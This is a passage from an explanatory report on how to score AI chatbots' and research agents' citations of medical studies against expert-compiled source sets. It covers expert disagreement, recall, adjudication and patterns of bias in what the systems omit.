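None of the 13 systems in the test averaged that much. The bonus ranged from 1.003 for GPT-4.1, which rarely searched the web, to 1.038 for GPT-5. The exact share isn't reported separately, but the formula limits it. GPT-5's bonus implies that the part in brackets was about 0.19, so its exact share was at most 0.19 ÷ 0.7, or 27%. It could have been zero if about 64% of GPT-5's citations were website matches. Even the best system on this measure therefore missed at least 73% of the approved pages.

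Sources hardly affect the overall ranking. GPT-5 had the highest source bonus but finished eighth, because the bonus raised its score by less than 4%. A report that cited none of the approved sources would lose only the bonus. The bonus alone is therefore a better measure of how well an agent chooses its sources than the combined score.

The benchmark includes website matches partly to allow for pages that move. These matches also give some credit to an agent that goes to a reliable institution. But large institutions publish on many subjects. If the approved list for the patient's question included a World Health Organization page on blood pressure, a page on malaria from the same site would count as a website match.

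A short list works best when the answer depends on a particular document. If the patient asks whether a regulator has approved a drug for people like her, the regulator's own page is the obvious source, and an answer that relies on a news article instead is clearly weaker. Because the page requires only one citation, even a short answer should include it.

The same list can't show whether an answer covers the evidence, because an agent could cite all four approved pages and still omit every trial with an unfavourable result. Precision is also of little use, because the experts never tried to list every acceptable source, and citing an excellent trial that isn't on the list would lower the score. A missed link may be harmless, since the same official figure often appears on more than one page. With only four links, each miss also lowers the exact share by 25 percentage points, so the score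 for a single question is weak evidence of how well the agent cites sources.

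## How far do experts agree on what belongs in the set?

Two expert panels can answer the same question with quite different lists of sources. Suppose two panels separately answer the patient's question about weight-loss medicine for people with high blood pressure. Each lists 40 studies, and 24 studies appear on both lists. If an evaluator takes the first panel's list as the gold source set, the second panel has a recall of 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, and the first panel would score the same against the second's list. A chatbot that also lists 40 studies, including 22 of the first panel's, has a recall of 55%. This is far below 100%, but only two studies short of the second panel's result.

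The panels may have found different articles, judged the same article differently or understood the question differently. Most measurements of these disagreements come from research on systematic reviews and search engines, and they suggest that 60% is realistic.

### Experts search differently

Dullea, Carrigan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, compared searches for 12 reviews at Ireland's Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA). For each review, a HIQA librarian built a conventional MEDLINE search, which an outside librarian then checked. Two more librarians, both with more than 20 years' experience, each built a MEDLINE search with PubReMiner, a text-mining tool that counts the words and subject terms in articles already known to be relevant. These two started from the same articles and protocol and followed written instructions that the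 team had revised after two trial runs.

Two librarians using the same tool, PubReMiner, found very different shares of the studies included in a review of tools for costing infectious disease outbreaks. One librarian's search found 83.87% of the studies and the other's found 38.71%, while the conventional search found 58.06%. These percentages match 26, 12 and 18 studies out of 31. Dullea and colleagues think the librarians chose and combined words from the tool's frequency tables in different ways.

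This was the only review in which a PubReMiner search found more than the conventional one. Across all 12 reviews, PubReMiner searches were generally less sensitive, and the results of the two librarians who used the tool did not differ significantly. The design slightly favoured the conventional searches because their results had gone into the reviews, while nobody screened the records that only PubReMiner had found.

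A full systematic review makes up for some of these differences by searching several databases and checking reference lists. A source set from one librarian's search of one database lacks these safeguards, and another librarian might have built a set twice the size.

### Experts judge the same article differently

Reviewers who read the same search results also choose different studies. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues, 2019), five teams of professional reviewers screened the same 2,472 abstracts on treatments for depression. A published review had included 42 of the trials in these abstracts. Each team used 300 abstracts to train a screening program, and one reviewer per team read the remaining 2,172 alone. These five reviewers recognised 65% to 89% of the remaining included trials, and 78% overall. Each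 reviewer's percentage is based on only 26 to 32 trials, so chance explains part of the spread.

A second reader catches most of what the first one misses. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020) reports a randomised trial with 280 participants, in which people working alone missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. However, pairs correctly rejected only 69% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 79% for a single reader. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* brings together three older studies of human screeners, which found sensitivities from 47% to 90%, but many of those screeners were students.

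*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews from one American centre. Reviewers' decisions on abstracts conflicted with the final list of included studies 10.76% of the time. The rate ranged from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care.

The 10.76% error rate overstates the problem because it counts both studies that a reviewer wrongly rejected and abstracts that a reviewer kept but that failed at the full-text stage. The reviews included 5.48% of all records, and each record received two decisions. An included study can have had at most one wrong rejection, because a study that both reviewers rejected was left out of the review. Wrong rejections therefore made up at most about 2.7% of decisions, so roughly three quarters or more of the errors were abstracts that reviewers kept unnecessarily.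 Many of these were deliberate caution, since the usual advice is to keep an abstract when in doubt.

Percentages of agreement can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how far reviewers agree on what to include. Suppose two reviewers each keep two of 100 records, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the records because both reject the other 96, but Cohen's kappa would be about zero, the level expected by chance. Similarly, in *Avoiding unnecessary hospitalisation for patients with chronic conditions*, three reviewers agreed on 97.2% of a sample of 177 records but had a kappa of only 0.36.

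Other reviews report low values too. In *Barriers and Facilitators to the Delivery of Physical Activity Promotion*, kappa was 0.29 for titles and abstracts and 0.50 for full texts. In *Measures of fidelity of delivery*, it stayed between 0.36 and 0.49 through three rounds of screening. Published values average higher, around 0.8, but most reviews don't publish a kappa, and teams that agreed well may be more willing to do so.

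Search-engine researchers have compared whole lists. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, had three assessors judge the same documents for each topic in a TREC collection. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports that the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between assessors ranged from 0.301 to 0.494. It also reports that when one assessor's relevant documents were scored against another's, recall was between 52.8% and 69.5% and precision between 60.5% and 81.9%. The two invented panels share 24 of the 56 studies that appear on at least one list, a similarity of 0.43, so they agree about as well as Voorhees's assessors did.

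### Experts read the question differently

Some disagreements begin before anyone reads an article, when judges decide what a query is asking for. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academics rejudge passages for 43 web queries from a 2019 TREC collection. The queries had no description of what the user wanted, so the judges wrote their own.

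Dysarthria is difficulty in speaking caused by poor muscle control. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one judge imagined someone who wants to know how cerebral palsy will affect their brother or sister. Another imagined a reader who already knows the medical terms and only needs the link between the two conditions. The second judge rejected nearly every passage that didn't name specific types of dysarthria. Kappa for this query was 0.06, which means the judges' agreement was hardly better than chance. Neither judge had made a mistake, since both had interpreted the query reasonably.

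Parry and colleagues then gave the judges fixed descriptions for three queries. Agreement was still lower on the query that had caused the most trouble before. They conclude that ambiguous query wording is the largest cause of disagreement, whichever description the judges receive, but three queries is a small sample.

The patient's question is just as open to interpretation. One panel might include trials in which people with high blood pressure were a subgroup, while the other accepts only trials in which every participant had it. Their lists would differ even if both searched perfectly and never misjudged an abstract. A panel's review protocol settles such points in advance, but only for that panel.

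An evaluator could compare the reference lists of two guidelines on one condition, or of two reviews on one question. This would show how much the two sets differ in practice, which is what matters for scoring an AI, but not why they differ. Low overlap could come from differences in searches, search dates, judgments, questions or health systems. To separate these causes, the evaluator would need both panels' protocols and their lists of excluded studies.

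### A human score to compare with

A chatbot with a recall of 55% is close to the human level if a second panel would reach 60%, and much of its shortfall may arise because the question leaves room for choice about which studies to include. If a second panel would reach 95%, the chatbot has missed studies that almost any expert would find. Every comparison should therefore report how well a second expert or team scores against the same set.

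The main studies of AI citations mostly don't measure how far experts agree with each other. Liu and colleagues scored three chatbots against Cochrane reviews but didn't score a second review team the same way. Sollini and colleagues and Bencze and colleagues used their own lists as the standard, so the humans score 100% by definition. Sollini and colleagues claim in their title that human researchers are superior to language models, but a second group of researchers would probably have missed some of the 18 studies too. In *TaxoBench*, the best agent originally tested found 21% of the papers cited in expert surveys, but we can't tell how poor that is without knowing how many of those papers another group of specialists would have cited.

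In Lau and Golder's test of Elicit on four topics, Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed. The reviewers had found about 94% of all the eligible studies known after the test, compared with about 40% for Elicit. The 94% is probably too high, because it doesn't account for studies that both missed. It still suggests that human disagreement explains little of Elicit's shortfall on those topics.

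Research on AI screening offers a better model. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested an AI platform on 160 abstracts and also recorded 22 disagreements between the human reviewers, which another researcher settled. The platform differed from the final human decisions on 29 abstracts. If two people read each abstract, one of them matched the final decision each time they disagreed, so an average reviewer differed from it on only 11 abstracts. That 11, rather than the 22 disagreements, is the figure to compare with the platform's 29. Even this comparison favours the humans, because their own votes determined most of the final decisions.

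A fair human score has to come from people who had no part in making the set. They also need to answer the same question as the AI and list about as many studies, because a chatbot that lists only 12 studies can find at most 30% of a set of 40.

The published human figures don't meet these conditions for a chatbot's answer:

| Source | What the people did | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dullea and colleagues | Built a MEDLINE search for one review | 39–84% |
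| Gartlehner and colleagues | Screened abstracts alone | 65–89% |
| *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* | Screened abstracts alone | 87% |
| *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* | Screened abstracts in pairs | 98% |
| Voorhees | Judged documents that another assessor also judged | 53–70% |

The screeners and assessors already had the relevant articles in front of them, so they didn't have to search. The librarians did have to search, but they could return thousands of records, and in most reviews fewer than 5% of their results were relevant. ChatGPT's 63.1% in the study by Liu and colleagues falls inside several of these ranges, but ChatGPT had to both find the studies and narrow them to one short list. To learn whether 63.1% is near the human level, someone would have to give a few librarians the same prompts.

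The level at which people agree isn't a fixed limit either. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) quotes Voorhees's estimate of a "practical upper bound" of 65% recall at 65% precision, and reports that systems that learn from a user's feedback can do considerably better. These systems can adapt to one person's idea of relevance, which a second assessor never sees. A chatbot given a review's full criteria has a similar advantage over one given only the patient's question.

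A system that scores above the human level may therefore only be matching one group's opinions well. Parry and colleagues treated their new judges as if they were search systems and scored them against the official judgments. They put the realistic maximum at about 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system orders its top ten results. Leading systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suspect that gains beyond 0.81 may come from matching the official assessors' preferences rather than from better searching.

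An AI with human-level recall may still leave out too many studies for the patient, who misses 18 of the first panel's 40 even if a second panel would have left out 16.

### Does disagreement change which system wins?

Disagreement between experts might lower every system's score without changing their ranking. If the evaluator replaces the first panel's list with the second's, one chatbot might drop from 55% to 45% and another from 30% to 22%, but the first chatbot would still score higher. This is the usual defence of test collections. In the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees argues that absolute scores have no meaning of their own, because they change with the assessor, and that differences in judgment matter only if they change the comparison.

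In 1996 there was almost no evidence on this point, as Harter (1996) complained in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*. Voorhees then ranked the same search systems using different assessors' judgments and compared the rankings. The usual measure for this is Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

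Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly reversed rankings have a tau of −1. In one of Voorhees's tests, tau was 0.8956, which means that about 5% of the pairs swapped places. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that tau was this high even though kappa between the two sets of judgments was only 0.52. A quarter of a century later, Parry and colleagues found almost the same tau, 0.897, with modern search systems and very low agreement between judges. *NormasTCU* (2026) uses a convention from Voorhees that treats rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent for practical purposes and those with a tau below 0.8 as noticeably different.

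These results come from dozens of systems and topics. Averaging over 48 topics mostly cancels out one assessor's odd decisions on a few of them. Romanov and colleagues compared seven AI agents on a single review, so they had no other topics to average over. Tau is also coarse when there are few systems. Three chatbots form only three pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

A high tau can also hide changes among the best systems, which matter to someone choosing between the top two chatbots. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a comparison of 75 search systems in which rankings by human judges and by a language model had a tau of 0.89. Some systems were so weak that any judge would have put them near the bottom. Without the lowest 15, tau fell to 0.84, which means that the two rankings ordered about 8% of the remaining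 pairs differently.

A system's rank can change a lot depending on who judged the items. In *NormasTCU*, a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, the third-place system fell to ninth when the researchers used one annotator's judgments. That annotator had judged 99 fewer items than the reference set contained, which may be part of the reason. But another annotator had judged 87 fewer, and using their judgments caused no comparable change.

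The defence fails if the judges share a bias that favours some systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that language-model judges placed all the search systems built on language models above a group of reference rankings that human judges had preferred. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't have corrected this. Human panels can also share a bias. If two panels searched only English-language databases, a chatbot that ignores other languages would do well against either panel's list, and their close agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is. Voorhees recommends a smaller fair set over a larger one that may be biased.

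The highest- and lowest-ranked chatbots in Liu and colleagues' study would probably keep their order if different experts chose the sources, because ChatGPT's recall was 45.8 percentage points above Gemini's over 20 reviews. The differences that Paris and colleagues found on five topics were too uncertain to rank the chatbots even with one set of experts. In both studies, a stable order would show which chatbot to prefer but not whether a patient can rely on it.

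### Using more than one set

The most direct remedy is to have two or more groups compile sets independently and to score the AI against each set. Scoring the groups' sets against one another then gives a human figure for comparison, and also reveals differences that can't be seen with only one set.

Suppose two chatbots each list 40 studies and find 22 of the 40 that the first panel chose, a recall of 55%. Neither finds any of the studies that only the second panel chose. All 22 of chatbot A's hits are among the 24 studies that both panels chose, so its recall against the second panel's 40 studies is also 55%. Chatbot B finds six of the shared studies and 16 that only the first panel chose, so its recall against the second panel is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

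An evaluator can account for this difference by treating the 24 shared studies as the core of the set and the 32 that only one panel chose as optional. The evaluator can then calculate recall on the core alone, so that a missing optional study doesn't count against the AI. Chatbot A's recall on the core is 92% and chatbot B's is 25%. For precision, both core and optional studies should count as correct. If only core studies counted, the second panel's own list would have a precision of only 60%, because 16 of its choices would count as errors.

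Another method is to weight each study by the number of experts who chose it. The shared studies count twice and the others once, for a total weight of 24 × 2 + 32, or 80. Chatbot A scores 44 ÷ 80, or 55%, and chatbot B scores 28 ÷ 80, or 35%. These scores equal the averages of each chatbot's two recall figures, so simple weighting adds nothing to an average when the panels' lists are equally long. It is more useful with many experts, because a study that nine of ten chose then counts far more than one that only one expert chose.

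| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against the first panel | 55% | 55% |
| Recall against the second panel | 55% | 15% |
| Recall on the core | 92% | 25% |
| Weighted recall | 55% | 35% |

One expert could also sort a single list into tiers, but such tiers are less dependable because grading is harder than deciding yes or no. When Parry and colleagues compared their judges with the official ones, overlap was 0.45 to 0.48 for a choice between relevant and not relevant, and 0.11 to 0.19 for four grades. TREC has nonetheless used graded judgments. Voorhees's *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* describes the web track of the ninth TREC, where assessors used a three-point scale and also picked the best pages. They did this because the search industry wanted tests to reward finding the best results instead of every relevant page.

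A core tends to favor large, famous trials because those are the studies every panel knows. In Liu and colleagues' results, chatbots were also more likely to find large trials, so core recall could overstate how well a chatbot finds less prominent evidence, including a small trial in people like the patient. The core also shrinks with each new panel if every panel has to agree, so with five panels it may be better to require three votes than five.

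More detailed instructions can reduce disagreement among experts before it affects the set. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts rated the quality of rehabilitation guidelines. Their agreement was poor to moderate, with intraclass correlations between −0.09 and 0.66 across six areas of quality (1 is perfect agreement). After the researchers wrote a workbook with examples for each score, the correlations rose to between 0.84 and 0.92.

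Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the experts had already done two rounds of scoring. They were also rating guidelines, not choosing sources. Still, a shared protocol would probably make two panels' lists more alike, partly because both panels would interpret the question the same way. The evaluator should therefore give the AI the same protocol. Otherwise the panels would agree on details, such as a minimum length of treatment, that the AI was never given.

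## When an AI departs from the set, is it error, bias or good judgement?

A chatbot can depart from a gold source set by citing studies the experts left out or by omitting studies they included. Citing an extra study is an error if the study has no bearing on the question. It is good judgement if the experts overlooked the study, or if they rejected it under a rule that doesn't matter to the person asking. Omissions are harder to interpret, because any short answer leaves out most of the evidence. They amount to bias when they follow a pattern, for example when the drug failed in most of the missing trials. Precision and recall can be identical in all these cases, so an evaluator has to look at the studies themselves.

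Liu and colleagues compared three chatbots' answers with Cochrane reviews and found that, on average, more than a third of the studies in an answer were not among those the reviewers had included. The reviewers had included 61.9% of the studies and excluded 11.4%, and the other 26.7% were on neither list. For an answer of average length, that is about seven included studies, one excluded study and three on neither list.

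### Studies that the reviewers had rejected

The chatbots cited 143 of the 932 excluded studies at least once. The table lists every reason Liu and colleagues recorded for excluding studies, and its last column applies each reason to the patient who asks about weight-loss medicines.

| Reason for exclusion | Studies | Would it be a bad citation for the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 37 | Weak evidence of benefit, but sometimes useful on harms |
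| Intervention | 34 | Only if her doctor couldn't prescribe that drug or dose |
| Comparator | 28 | Weak if there was no control group |
| Population | 25 | Only if the participants were very unlike her |
| Insufficient or unavailable data | 15 | Usually |
| Timing or follow-up | 11 | Rarely, if the answer mentions how long the trial lasted |
| Publication or trial status | 8 | Usually |
| Setting | 6 | Rarely |
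| No specific criterion given | 5 | Impossible to tell |
| Outcome | 2 | Yes, if the trial measured nothing she asked about |
| Unit of analysis | 2 | Possibly, because the statistics may be unsound |

The counts add up to 173 because 29 studies had more than one reason. (The paper gives the comparator group as 20.3% of the 143 studies, but 28 of 143 is 19.6%.)

Some of these citations would be bad for almost any reader. The group for publication or trial status contains retracted and withdrawn trials, as well as protocols and registry entries without usable results. A patient can't learn from a protocol whether a drug works. But the group also contains duplicate reports of trials, which are harmless. In the group with insufficient data, the reviewers couldn't establish whether a study was eligible or couldn't obtain its results. A chatbot that bases a firm claim on such a study has the same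 problem.

The studies rejected for their design or comparator are less clear. If a trial had no control group, nobody knows whether the participants would have lost the weight anyway. But a large observational study may still be the best source on a rare side effect. The prompts asked for primary studies without requiring randomised trials, so the chatbots broke no instruction by citing these studies. They would be at fault if they presented them to the patient as being as strong as randomised trials.

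When reviewers exclude a study because of its intervention, population, timing or setting, the reason often reflects only the review's narrower question. Suppose a trial enrolled 3,000 people with obesity, 1,200 of whom had high blood pressure, and the investigators didn't report results for those 1,200 separately. Reviewers who study only people with high blood pressure would have to exclude it, though the patient would probably want to know about it. Reviewers also use the population category for trials in the wrong participants, such as children, which would be of little use to her. An evaluator therefore has to read the specific reason for excluding each study, not just its category.

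The chatbots favoured the studies that the reviewers accepted. An average answer cited 39.2% of a review's included studies but only 5.0% of its excluded ones. The reviewers had found the excluded studies promising enough to consider before rejecting them, so the chatbots were doing more than picking papers on roughly the right topic. However, a chatbot that had read an earlier edition of the review would show the same pattern. The three chatbots also agreed less on the excluded studies. Of those cited at all, all three chatbots cited a third of the included studies but only 16 of the 143 excluded ones (11%). This is what one would expect if many of the excluded studies were chance picks and few were famous trials.

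These counts include each study once, however often it was cited. A retracted trial that appeared in 30 answers counts the same as a harmless duplicate report that appeared in one, so the counts don't show how often a patient would receive a bad citation.

### Studies on neither list

Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 26.7% of studies on neither list were irrelevant, too new for the review or related in some other way. They call for independent experts to judge these studies. Until someone does, the chatbots' precision by Cochrane's own criteria could be anywhere from 61.9%, if none of these studies is eligible, to 88.6%, if all of them are.

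The answer depends partly on how often careful reviewers miss eligible studies. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues built otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles against a review's criteria and extract the data. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, they used it to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original authors had found 64. Two people reviewed every discrepancy.

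The 50 extra studies include some that appeared after the original searches, because otto-SR also updated the reviews. If the reviewers had missed all 50, they would have found only 56% of the eligible evidence, and many out-of-set citations might be discoveries. The first version of the abstract, which infoDOCKET (2025) reproduced, reported missed studies separately, with a median of two per review and the middle half of the reviews between 1 and 6.5. The later abstract gives only the combined total.

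Reviewers may have had no chance to see a study even if it was published before their search date. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* describes an attempt to repeat the searches of 23 Cochrane reviews, which often returned a different number of records than the reviews had reported. Databases change their records, reviewers also use sources other than databases, and published search strategies contain errors. The researchers excluded everything published after each review's search date so that their comparison used only evidence from the same period. A count of missed studies should also exclude anything published after the search date.

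Soon after the preprint appeared, Justin Clark of Bond University pointed out that otto-SR did only two of a review's big tasks and did not search for studies itself. Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, reproduces his comments from a news report in *Nature*. If otto-SR only reads what a search returns, its extra studies show what reviewers overlook or misjudge among their results, but little about eligible studies the search missed. A chatbot searching the open web might find some of those. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* provides a small piece of evidence on how many studies searches miss. In that study, a language model read every title and abstract in a database extract, and Cochrane's standard search filter for randomised trials had missed only one article.

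When Cao and colleagues also compared otto-SR with human researchers in screening, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible articles in five reviews and the researchers found 81.7%. Cao (2026), in a conference abstract with the same title as the preprint, calls the system's performance "superhuman". That seems too strong, because pairs of screeners missed only 3% of relevant studies in an earlier randomised trial. Cao's recruits may have been less practised, or their task may have been harder. The comparison used the original reviews' decisions as the standard, so if otto-SR included an eligible study that the reviewers had wrongly rejected, that would have counted as a mistake.

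Outsiders have had little opportunity to check these results. According to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page compiled by a health librarian, the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, so the librarian couldn't assess it. *meta-pipe* (2026), a paper about another automated review system, notes that otto-SR's evaluation is a preprint that relied on language models as judges, but still credits otto-SR with a standard of validation that its own system hasn't reached. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, conclude that research in this area rarely reports safeguards that others can verify. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* tested GPT-5 by having it rank the abstracts for 25 Cochrane reviews, and concluded that people still need to read every abstract.

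Chatbots that answer a question directly have been worse at finding studies that reviewers missed. None of the five systems that Paris and colleagues tested found an eligible study that the manual searches had missed. This is compatible with otto-SR's results, because otto-SR worked through about 12,000 records per review, while most of the chatbots' lists had fewer than ten articles, so otto-SR had far more chances to find a missed study. Elicit, which found 11 missed studies on four topics, falls between otto-SR and the chatbots.

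### Letting experts judge the additions

The most direct way to find out whether an added study belongs in the set is to ask experts who don't know where it came from. In *blind adjudication*, the evaluator collects the AI's out-of-set citations, removes anything that identifies the system, and mixes them with studies from the set and studies the reviewers rejected. Two experts separately apply the review's criteria to each study, and a third settles their disagreements.

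The familiar studies serve as a check on the judges. If the experts accept only 80% of the studies already in the set, they are stricter than the original reviewers and might reject an AI's addition that the reviewers would have included. If they accept most of the studies the reviewers rejected, they are more lenient. Without these controls, nobody would notice if the AI's additions were held to a different standard from the rest of the set.

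The experts should also judge whether the study would help the person who asked. A trial in a mixed population can fail the review's criteria and still be a sensible citation for the patient. Recording both judgements keeps a citation from looking like an error just because the patient's question was broader than the review's.

Suppose a chatbot cites 20 studies, 12 of which are in a set of 40. Its precision is 60% and its recall 30%. The experts judge the other eight by the review's criteria and accept three, which join the set:

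adjudicated precision = (12 + 3) ÷ 20 = 75%

adjudicated recall = (12 + 3) ÷ (40 + 3) = 35%

This correction is unfair if the experts examine only one system. Suppose a second chatbot also cites 20 studies, 12 of them in the original set. Three of its other eight are also eligible, but they are different from the first chatbot's three. The table shows how the results for both chatbots change as the experts judge more studies. In the last row, librarians also run a new search and find ten eligible studies that neither chatbot cited.

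| What the experts judge | Studies in the set | First chatbot: precision, recall | Second chatbot: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60%, 30% | 60%, 30% |
| The first chatbot's additions | 43 | 75%, 35% | 60%, 28% |
| Both chatbots' additions | 46 | 75%, 33% | 75%, 33% |
| Both chatbots' additions and a new human search | 56 | 75%, 27% | 75%, 27% |

The chatbots are equally good throughout. The first appears to be well ahead in the second row because only the new sources it found were added to the set, and each one counts as a miss for the other chatbot. Pooling the additions from every system removes that advantage, much as search-engine evaluations pool results before judging them.

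Pooling the chatbots' lists can add only studies that at least one of them found, so adjudication tends to make AI systems as a group look better than they are. A new human search corrects for this by looking for eligible studies that all of them missed. In the example, it lowers recall to 27%, below the 30% that both chatbots had before adjudication.

*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an AI system that carries out a complete *meta-analysis*, a statistical combination of results from several studies. The developers compared the system's selection with the seven studies in a human meta-analysis of the persuasiveness of messages written by language models. The system included eight studies, five of which were in the human set, giving it a precision of 62.5% and a recall of 71.4%.

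The developers then examined the three additions. One had appeared after the human team's search date, and another was a preprint on ResearchGate, a site the team hadn't searched. The developers accepted both, which raised precision to 87.5%. The third measured whether people preferred the messages rather than were persuaded by them, and the lead author on the human meta-analysis judged it not directly relevant.

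The corrected recall of 85.7% is harder to defend. It credits AutoSynthesis with six of the original seven studies, one more than before, but leaves the two accepted studies out of the set. With them, the set would have nine studies, seven of which AutoSynthesis had included, and recall would be 78%. The correction is also one-sided, as in the second row of the table, because the only additions came from the system under examination. The lead author, who acted as judge, knows the criteria better than anyone but has a stake in whether the original list was complete.

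### Grading a list without a set

Experts can also grade an AI's references directly, with no fixed set. In *DeepER-Med*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own deep research agent of the same name this way. Eleven biomedical experts contributed 100 questions from their research, such as what role diet plays in the progression of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. DeepER-Med and three established systems (OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's Deep Search) answered each question. The expert who wrote the question then graded the four answers without knowing which system produced each one.

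The experts rated the references as highly relevant, broadly relevant or partly irrelevant. DeepER-Med received the top rating for 81 of the 100 questions, and its best rival received it for 59. The gap in answer accuracy was smaller, 77 to 69.

This method avoids several problems of a fixed set. A new trial or an unusual but suitable source earns full credit, and the grader knows exactly what the question meant. The method also works for questions that no systematic review has addressed. That probably includes many of these questions, since more than half were about basic biological mechanisms.

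However, DeepER-Med had some advantages in the test. Its developers ran the evaluation, and the experts who graded the answers co-wrote the paper. The team also rewrote every answer to fit DeepER-Med's own format, which helped to hide the systems' identities but may have weakened the other three systems' answers. Each question had only one grader, so we don't know how often a second expert would have agreed. The 22-point lead may well be real, but independent researchers need to confirm it.

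Grading references for relevance also does little to detect omissions. A list of five excellent references can earn the top rating even if it leaves out 30 others, and a grader will notice a gap only if she remembers the missing study. Experts sometimes do, as a separate exercise showed. Three clinicians reviewed DeepER-Med's answers about eight cancer cases that a hospital's tumour board had discussed, and rated the evidence as only partly reliable in three cases because it didn't fully cover earlier studies. In two of those, the conclusion still agreed with the board's recommendation.

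### Looking for a pattern in what is missing

A gold source set is most useful for studying omissions, because it includes the studies that the AI could have cited but didn't. An evaluator can record several properties of every study in the set and compare the cited studies with the uncited ones. If a chatbot cites 12 of 40 studies and the other 28 have similar properties, its list is incomplete but not biased in those respects. If the 28 differ consistently from the 12, the patient gets a distorted picture of the evidence even though every citation is sound.

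Four properties deserve a place in such a test:

- size, because larger trials give more precise results;
- date, because treatments and standards of care change;
- funding, because a manufacturer has an interest in the outcome of its own trial;
- direction of result, meaning whether the trial favoured the treatment.

The properties overlap, so the evaluator needs a method that separates them, such as the regression Liu and colleagues used. It is also better to score each answer separately than to check whether a study appeared in any of 36 answers, because the patient receives only one answer, and a study that appears in one of the 36 is missing from the other 35.

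A pattern in an AI's citations isn't necessarily a fault. A preference for recent trials might be sensible for a drug whose dose has changed and harmful for one that researchers tested thoroughly 20 years ago. DeepER-Med sometimes erred in the opposite direction. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that famous older studies occasionally overshadowed newer findings in its answers.

### Is the preference for large trials a bias?

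Each doubling of a trial's size raised its odds of appearing by 50%, the clearest pattern in Liu and colleagues' data. They call this a bias but suggest that chatbots may treat size as a sign of reliable evidence, as many experts would. Both readings have some merit, and the arithmetic of meta-analysis shows when each applies.

A meta-analysis gives each trial a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (*v* + *t*)

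Here *v* is the uncertainty in the trial's own result, which shrinks as the trial gets larger, and *t* is how much the true effect differs from one trial to another. (Both are variances.) Suppose *v* is 0.04 for a trial with 100 participants and 0.004 for one with 1,000. If the drug has the same effect everywhere, *t* is zero, and the larger trial has ten times the weight of the smaller. If the effect varies between groups of patients and *t* is 0.04, the larger trial has only 1.8 times the weight.

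Suppose a set contains 40 trials, five with 1,000 participants and 35 with 100. A chatbot that cites only the five large ones has a recall of 12.5%. If the effect is the same everywhere, those five trials carry 59% of the total weight, and the chatbot has chosen about as well as anyone could with five citations. If the effect varies as in the example, they carry only 21%, and the answer omits most of the evidence, including whatever the small trials could reveal about who benefits.

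Preferring large trials is usually reasonable in a short answer to a patient. It becomes a fault when the answer presents five large trials as all the existing research, or leaves out a small trial that is the only one done in people like her.

A researcher preparing a systematic review needs the small trials because twenty inconclusive trials can give a clear answer when combined. Small trials with disappointing results are also more likely to remain unpublished. Reviewers look for signs of this by comparing the results of small and large trials, which they can't do with a list of only large ones.

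The chatbots may also have cited large trials because they are famous. If so, their choices will look sensible when the famous trials are also good ones, and will go wrong when they aren't. Liu and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Further tests could narrow the possibilities. Cochrane reviewers rate each included trial's risk of bias from how its investigators ran it, and an evaluator could add those ratings to the regression. If the effect of size then disappeared, the chatbots would seem to be selecting for quality. If it persisted among trials with equal ratings, fame would be a likelier cause. An evaluator could also give a chatbot the abstracts of all 40 trials, without titles, authors or journals, and ask it to choose ten. Any preference for size would then have to come from the abstracts. A third test would be to analyse each user role separately. Liu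 and colleagues combined the patient, the clinician and the researcher in their regression, but a chatbot with good judgement should give the researcher more of the small trials.

### Does the AI leave out unfavourable results?

Omissions matter most when they depend on which way a study's results point, because they can then reverse the conclusion. A patient whose chatbot favors large trials gets a less complete answer but could still reach the right view of the drug. If the chatbot favors trials in which the drug worked, she will think it works better than it does.

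Neither Liu and colleagues nor Paris and colleagues tested funding or direction of result. Liu and colleagues suggest further properties to study, but these two aren't among them.

The test compares the chatbot's citations with a random choice from the set. Suppose 24 of the 40 trials in a set favour the drug, and a chatbot cites 12 of the 40. If the results made no difference to its choice, about seven of the 12 would be favourable (12 × 24 ÷ 40 = 7.2). If 11 are, the chatbot has cited 46% of the favourable trials and 6% of the others. A random choice of 12 would include 11 or more favourable trials less than 1% of the time.

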